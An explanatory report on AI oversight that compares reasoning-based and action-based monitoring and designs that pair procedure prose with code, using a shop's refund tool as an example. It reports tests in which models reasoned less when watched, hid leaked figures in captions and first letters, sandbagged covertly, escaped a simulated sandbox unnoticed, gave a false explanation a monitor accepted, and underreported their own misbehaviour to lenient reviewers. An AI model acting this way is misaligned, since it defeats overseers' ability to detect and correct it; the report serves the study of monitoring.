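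According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Astra can also solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for previously tested models was about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, which used a different set of tasks, gives a rough estimate of 15 to 40 minutes.

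OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) attributes models' growing ability to reason without writing to better basic training and some design changes. It also finds that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. It calls both abilities imperfect measures, but concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

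This weakens part of the case against code. If agents increasingly leave their motives out of their reasoning, an organization that moves a procedure into code loses less evidence of intent than it would have in 2025, and has more reason to want actions it can check.

### How much actions show on their own

Taylor and colleagues, who interviewed 25 experts for the UK AI Security Institute's report in May 2026, describe action-only monitoring as a minimum for oversight that isn't sufficient by itself. It works when the harmful action is obviously incriminating, such as copying a company's secret files to a stranger's server, whatever the agent wrote beforehand. But a $49 refund to a customer with a broken vase looks the same whether the agent was being fair or trying to raise its ratings.

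The tests of Astra show the same pattern. Monitors that could see its actions detected sabotage significantly better than monitors that saw only its reasoning, which reverses the overall result from December 2025. Sabotage involves conspicuous steps such as transferring protected files. In a related test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Astra wrote much less reasoning, and none in some successful attacks, but a monitor with the full record still caught every attack.

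A monitor that sees only a model's actions may do better because the model is bad at hiding what it does, rather than because it is more open. Action-only monitors did better with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol on several tests. In one, both models leaked the same confidential figures. Sol hid them in places such as picture captions and the first letters of words, while Astra usually put them in conspicuous blocks of code. OpenAI concluded that Astra was no less intent on hiding the leak but was worse at it.

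Actions reveal least when the harm is doing something badly on purpose. A wrong answer to an exam question looks the same whether the model didn't know or was pretending. OpenAI told Astra and Sol to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught Sol almost every time, but caught Astra on fewer than 11% of the questions it deliberately got wrong. The first stage of the monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice, which sees the whole record, caught close to none for either model. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra underperforming covertly.

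*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which the Institute published on 2 December 2026, reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the Institute had expected. One experiment tested whether models could break out of a simulated sandbox under a monitor that saw only their actions. In the sandbox with the weakest protection, 45% of attempts by a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, according to 凤凰网科技. The figure was below 15% for earlier models and 32% for a newer model that the Institute identifies only by the code name DERWENT.

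These percentages exclude runs in which a model refused to try. Mythos 5.2, which the Institute tested with its safeguards switched off, refused in 64% of runs. In 100 runs, it would make about 36 attempts, of which about 16 would succeed unnoticed. The remaining attempts include both failures and escapes that raised an alarm, so the 45% figure isn't enough to calculate the monitor's miss rate.

The monitor caught nearly all cases in which escaping required the most complicated actions. That is encouraging for monitors that can see each action, but a registered tool may reduce this advantage by hiding many steps behind one call. Moving a procedure into code can therefore lower the floor that Taylor and colleagues describe, unless the tool reports its steps. This too is an inference, because the published results don't compare separate actions with stored tools.

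### How OpenAI monitors its own coding agents

OpenAI's employees use coding agents throughout the company, and OpenAI relies on both kinds of evidence to monitor those agents. In March 2026, Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI restated the company's commitment not to apply training pressure directly to its leading models' reasoning. They also announced that OpenAI would report how well each new model can control its reasoning, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. These reports showed the large increase for Astra.

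By September, OpenAI's monitoring system read the whole record of a run, including reasoning, tool calls and results. It covered training runs, evaluations and employees' use of Codex, the company's coding agent. The system gives each suspected problem a priority and immediately alerts the security team to those with the highest priority. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company now applies similar monitoring whenever customers use Astra with tools.

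Some of these safeguards were recent. OpenAI introduced stricter controls on training and evaluations after its agents gained unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in an attack that Winter (2026) describes in *Suspicious Minds*. According to Astra's system card, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards again when it determined that the model might reach the cyber capability level it classes as critical. The company paused any use of Astra that lacked the new safeguards, which included monitoring, until they were in place.

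OpenAI's tests suggest the combination works better than either part. In the sabotage experiment, a sensitive monitor with the full record missed almost nothing. The practical system did less well because Astra sometimes avoided the highest priority and so didn't trigger an immediate alert. Tomek Korbak, first author on the 2025 paper, was working at OpenAI when Astra came out. In a post that The Stack quotes, Korbak was "deeply worried" by the trend and wrote that monitoring a model's reasoning "has no good substitute now".

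One of the monitor's rare failures with the full record involved a false explanation. Astra had secret instructions to run a model on an unmonitored server. It changed the system to allow this while also doing its assigned work, and described the change as a permitted test with a narrow scope. The monitor could see both the action and the explanation, and it accepted the explanation.

The agent that exempted the twelve customers could do the same by writing that they belonged to a service tier. An investigator would still be better off with that sentence than with the code alone, because somebody can check the claim. For example, if the agent wrote that finance had already approved these accounts, the manager could ask finance.

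## Keeping the reasons and the code together

An explanation helps an investigator only if it is still attached to the code when something goes wrong. The agent's sentence about high ratings was in the record of a March session, and nobody who opened the refund function in June would have found it. Some researchers therefore store a procedure's prose and code as one object, so anyone who finds the code also finds the prose.

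On this view, an overseer need not lose anything when a procedure moves into code, provided that the prose and the code continue to agree as people edit them, the stated reasons are true, and somebody reads those reasons.

### Three ways to store them

*SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026) stores each procedure as a Jupyter notebook, a common document format that mixes text with runnable code and keeps the code's output beneath it. Each step has a short statement of intent, a procedure in prose, optional code, and checks to run before and after. For example, one step opens a page on GitLab, a website for managing software projects, and the check after it confirms that the expected fields are on the page.

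The agent tries the code first. If the result fails the check, the agent follows the prose procedure, and if that fails too, it works from the intent alone. A prose step can become code after enough successful runs, and it goes back to prose if the code needs repairing too often.

This order works when a website has moved its buttons, but it could be dangerous for payments. Suppose the refund code rejects a $60 claim, and the check that follows passes only if a payment was made. The rejection would count as a failure, so the agent would move on to the prose and then to an intent such as "refund the customer". The shop would have to write the check so that a rejection counts as a valid result.

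*Skill-as-Pseudocode* (Li, Zang et al., 2026) keeps the procedure as text but makes it more like a program. It uses software to find similar passages in a library of skills and a model to draft a contract for each group. The contract states when the procedure applies, its inputs and outputs, what must be true before and after, and any side effects. Each original passage becomes a short line such as `invoke(move, object="laptop 1", dest="desk 1")`. When an agent retrieves the skill, it gets this line, the contract and the original wording. The computer doesn't execute any of it, so the agent can still skip a step.

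To be accepted, a contract must pass four automatic checks: its words must occur in the source passages, those passages must mention each input, the short line must be able to replace the passage without breaking the file's layout, and any attached script must not do anything dangerous, such as deleting files. The first check doesn't detect what the contract leaves out, so a refund contract that omitted "ask a colleague" could pass because every word it did contain would be in the source. Li and colleagues warn that their method may simplify or move caveats, and they recommend human review where compliance, safety or access control is at stake.

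In *AIP*, Blumenfeld and Webber (2026) propose the Agent Instruction Protocol, which turns a skill into a graph. Each step has declared inputs and outputs and is either a script or a prose description. For example, a skill for detecting planets around other stars has a prose step for choosing a search method and a script that runs the search. The compiler keeps the original skill file in a folder called `source`. The agent reads the graph and is supposed to follow it, but nothing yet forces it to.

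None of the three designs has a field for reasons. A notebook records what each step should achieve, and the protocol records the purpose of the whole skill, but a reason such as "finance must approve larger sums" would be recorded only if somebody included it in the prose. In El Hattami and colleagues' example, the first version of a notebook has a section headed "Reasoning", which explains why the agent needed to log in first. The released version has headings for intent, procedure and metadata, but none for reasoning.

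### What the tests measured

| Design | Test | Comparison | Success without | Success with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SKILL.nb | 812 website tasks | The best of three other methods | 49.8% | 53.7% |
| Skill-as-Pseudocode | 402 text games about household tasks | Ordinary prose skills | 11.7% | 20.4% |
| Agent Instruction Protocol | 27 varied tasks, five runs each | Skills written by people | 53.3% | 67.4% |

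All three tests measured whether agents completed tasks, not whether a person could find an error in a procedure, predict what an agent would do or explain a past run. The table is therefore not evidence about oversight. El Hattami and colleagues present their automatic checks as a replacement for the human oversight that some other systems rely on when a run fails.

The results give a practical reason to keep the prose and the code together. On 258 of the harder website tasks, the full notebook system succeeded 38.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% when it could use only prose and 31.0% when it could use only code. Old notebooks also did not hurt performance after a major update to GitLab. Agents with notebooks from the old version completed 111 of 180 tasks on the new one, and agents that started fresh completed 110. With *Agent Workflow Memory*, which stores routines as text, using old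 routines reduced the number of completed tasks from 88 to 62.

Li and colleagues found that an older model, GPT-4o mini, also did best when it had the concrete original wording beside the abstract contract. In one set of 134 games, the agent won 16 with ordinary prose, 13 with only the contract and 30 with the contract and the original wording together.

The cause of the gain in Blumenfeld and Webber's test is less clear. Their compiler wrote new scripts as well as the graph, and they didn't test the same scripts in an ordinary skill file. The scripts alone might account for the improvement.

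Blumenfeld and Webber come closest to testing oversight when they describe a repair. A compiled skill for writing job offers failed all five runs. An agent traced the fault to a single step, where a script looked for a field called `RELOCATION` instead of `RELOCATION_PACKAGE`. After a change to the compiler's instructions, the new version passed all five. Tracing a failure to one step helps an investigator, but the paper describes only two such repairs and doesn't compare them with repairs to prose.

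They also propose searching a whole library of skills for those with no approval step, which would immediately find the original refund function. They haven't tested this, and someone would still have to decide which of those skills need an approval step.

### The refund tool with its reasons

The shop could go further than any of these designs and give each part of the refund tool six entries. Here are two of the parts:

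| Entry | The $50 limit | Unusual accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Source sentence | "Refund damaged orders up to $50 if the customer reports the damage within 30 days." | "If the account looks unusual, or you are unsure, ask a colleague before paying." |
| Reason | Finance must approve larger sums (confirmed by the finance officer) | None recorded |
| Code | `if order.total > 50: return "refused: over $50"` | `if judge_account(order) != "ordinary": return ask_colleague(order)` |
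| Test | Pays at $50, refuses at $51 | Six $49 claims in a day from a new account: the sixth goes to a colleague |
| Open question | Should a $60 claim go to finance instead? | What would make an old account unusual? |
| Last change | 3 November 2026, the programmer | 17 November 2026, an agent |

Here `judge_account` is a call to a model, which answers "ordinary", "unusual" or "unsure".

The source sentence may be the most useful entry. In this format, the sentence that the original programmer left out would have appeared with no code beneath it. The compiler that Dantanarayana and colleagues built also links each requirement to its source passage, which allows the same comparison.

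The table also shows that the manager never explained in the original prose why unusual accounts need a second look. An agent shouldn't fill in that entry with a guess, even an obvious one like fraud, because later readers would take it for the manager's reason.

Not every earlier loss is repaired:

| What the move to code lost | Does the paired version restore it? |
|---|---|
| The reason for the limit | Yes |
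| The instruction to ask a colleague | Yes |
| Rejected alternatives, such as paying $50 of a $60 claim | Only if somebody writes them down |
| Room to interpret "unusual" | Yes, but only at the step that calls the model |
| A fresh reading of the whole complaint | No |
| A view of the steps inside each run | No, unless the tool also logs them |
| Evidence of the author's intent | A statement that somebody can check |

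The manager can't read the code, but she can read all the other rows of the refund tool's record. She could answer the open question about $60 claims, which the programmer had no authority to settle.

### After ten edits

Suppose finance raises its threshold to $100. The programmer changes the number in the code and in the test, and the test passes. The source sentence still has $50, and the manager, who reads only the prose, gives customers the wrong limit. If one edit in 20 left the prose out of date, the chance of at least one mismatch after ten edits would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

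Nobody has measured that rate for agents' procedures. None of the tests of the three designs checked whether the prose and the code still agreed after repeated changes. The closest evidence comes from comments, the notes programmers write beside their code, which can also stop matching it because the computer ignores them.

Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *We Must Have Missed This Comment*, searched the comments in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system and found 83,241 mentions of functions by name. Their tool flagged 869 of these, about 1%, because the function no longer existed under that name. People checked 200 of the flagged mentions and found that 178 needed repair. They also checked 200 mentions that the tool had passed and found two that were outdated. That rate would mean roughly 800 more in the whole kernel, though an estimate based on two cases is uncertain.

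A rate of 1% or 2% is low for a program that takes in about 13,000 sets of changes every two to three months. But the tool looked only for comments that named a missing function, which are the easiest outdated comments to detect. It would miss a comment that gave an obsolete reason for a limit but named no missing function.

Some of the errors had lasted a long time. One comment from January 2010 explained a line of code by referring to a function that a programmer removed that April. Both the comment and the line stayed for more than 15 years, although the line no longer had any purpose. The researchers found the useless line because of the outdated comment.

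A disagreement between prose and code can therefore be valuable, because it shows that one of them is wrong. *Investigating the Impact of Code Comment Inconsistency on Bug Introducing* (Radmanesh, Imani et al., 2024) describes earlier work that found 60 disagreements between comments and code in four large software projects. The code was wrong in 33 of them and the comment in 27.

Radmanesh and colleagues found that changes that left a comment out of date were about 1.5 times as likely to lead to a bug soon afterwards. The outdated comments may have misled people, or programmers in a hurry may have both neglected the comments and made mistakes in the code. Radmanesh and colleagues also cite a study of three programs in which 97% of comment changes came in the same revision as the related code change. If programmers don't update a comment along with the code, they seem unlikely to return to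 it later.

Prose and code can be inconsistent as soon as a procedure is converted. Some of the household skills that Li and colleagues converted still had examples with the command "put", although the game accepted only "move". Their system needed a separate pass by a model to find and rewrite such examples.

### When one agent writes both halves

An agent can update the prose and the code in the same edit, which should reduce drift between them. But doing so can also make their agreement less informative. If an agent exempts twelve customers from the check on unusual accounts and gives the reason as "service tier", the prose matches the code even if the agent had a different reason.

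Agents are fairly reliable at describing what their code does. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents. They classed 1.7% as clear mismatches, with rates from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. Their scoring method missed nearly half of the clear mismatches in a hand-labelled sample, so the true rate is probably higher. Among 432 full or partial mismatches, the most common type (45%) was a description of a change the agent hadn't made. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also found agents' descriptions generally consistent with their edits.

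Both studies compare the description with the code, so they can't show whether a stated reason is true. Evidence on whether models volunteer facts that count against them is more relevant to that question. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) tested this with four models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6.

The researchers gave the models questions meant to tempt them into misbehaving. Some contained a hint or a leaked answer that might sway the model, and others asked for advice and included a personal detail, such as the user's age, that might bias it. Each model could call a tool to report its own misbehaviour to an AI or human monitor. The report had fields for the reason, the severity and a quotation as evidence, much like the shop's record. GPT-5 read each session separately and decided which cases warranted a report.

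When reporting was optional, the models reported about 16% of the cases that warranted it. Requiring at least one call to the monitoring tools raised the figure to about 87%. Telling the models that their evaluation depended on using the tools raised it to 147%, so they filed more reports than there were cases. Almost all the increase was in minor matters. So if the shop makes "Reason" a compulsory entry, it will probably get more text, but not necessarily the facts it most needs.

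The paper seems to show that models never called their own misbehaviour severe, even when they admitted it. It states that they never reported severe misbehaviour, but it also describes a case that GPT-5 rated as severe and DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported as minor. The models also tended to choose the monitor likely to be most lenient. When the options were an AI and three ranks of human reviewer, they sent almost no reports to the most senior reviewer.

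Golchin and Wetter interpret the low figure as unwillingness, because the models are good at using tools. But a model can be good at using tools and still not notice that a hint swayed its answer. Either way, a blank or harmless entry doesn't show the shop that there was nothing to report. The study didn't test stored tools or the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It also cites work in which training agents to report their own scheming reduced undetected scheming more than comparable outside monitors did, so the 16% isn't a fixed limit.

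### Who reads the record

A clear explanation beside the code does little good if nobody opens the file, and in Gong and colleagues' data, pull requests received fewer than one review on average. Those with clearly mismatched descriptions averaged 0.42 reviews and the rest 0.74, although some of the mismatched ones were unfinished drafts that probably didn't need a review.

Records like the shop's at least shorten the reading. At about 250 words per tool, the manager could read the prose for all 500 tools in about ten and a half hours, while the programmer would need 200 hours to read the code. Reading the prose for the 20 tools that pay out money would take 25 minutes. But the manager would learn only what each author had written about the code, and would need the programmer or an independent check to find out whether it was accurate.

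El Hattami and colleagues' notebooks can hold screenshots, logs and error messages from past runs. This evidence would help someone investigate a bad refund, but it also makes the file longer and harder to compare with its previous version. In that system, other agents usually review the notebooks and decide which changes to keep.

### Checks and reviews

The shop can independently check whether the prose and the code agree. *CASCADE* (2026) looks for mismatches between code and documentation by generating tests automatically. The shop could give a second model only the source sentences, have it write tests, and run them on the code. Because that model would never see the function, the code could not lead it to leave out a test for asking a colleague.

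Such checks can also run when somebody edits the code. *Larger Is Not Always Better* (2025) presents a method that compares each code change with the existing comment and flags the comment if the change has made it outdated. Repairs still need a person. Sun and colleagues' tool suggested useful corrections for 89% of the mentions they checked, but only 42.5% were ready to use as written. Kernel developers had accepted 50 of the 75 corrections the team submitted.

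Testing the code cannot confirm a stated reason, so the shop's record names the finance officer, whom the manager can ask.

The shop could also require a review whenever the prose or the code changes, with the manager approving the prose and the programmer approving the code. This would have caught the edit that raised the limit to $100 and left the old sentence in place. It wouldn't help if finance changed its threshold and nobody edited the tool. That kind of drift may be common, since about 60% of the function references that Sun and colleagues traced pointed to a different file, where someone could make a change without seeing the comment. The shop would therefore need to have finance keep a list of the tools that depend on its rules, or set a fixed date for rechecking each reason.

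For the most serious steps, the shop could leave the decision out of the code and keep it in prose, where an agent can use judgement. However, agents often skip written steps. *GENESIS* (2026) describes a system of agents for research on 6G mobile networks. These agents may skip, reorder or improvise on the prose parts of a skill, so any step where that would be unacceptable goes into a script instead.

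The refund tool can use both approaches. The script should send every unusual account to a colleague, who should decide whether to pay. If the colleague also writes a sentence explaining the decision, the shop gets a reason from someone other than the agent.
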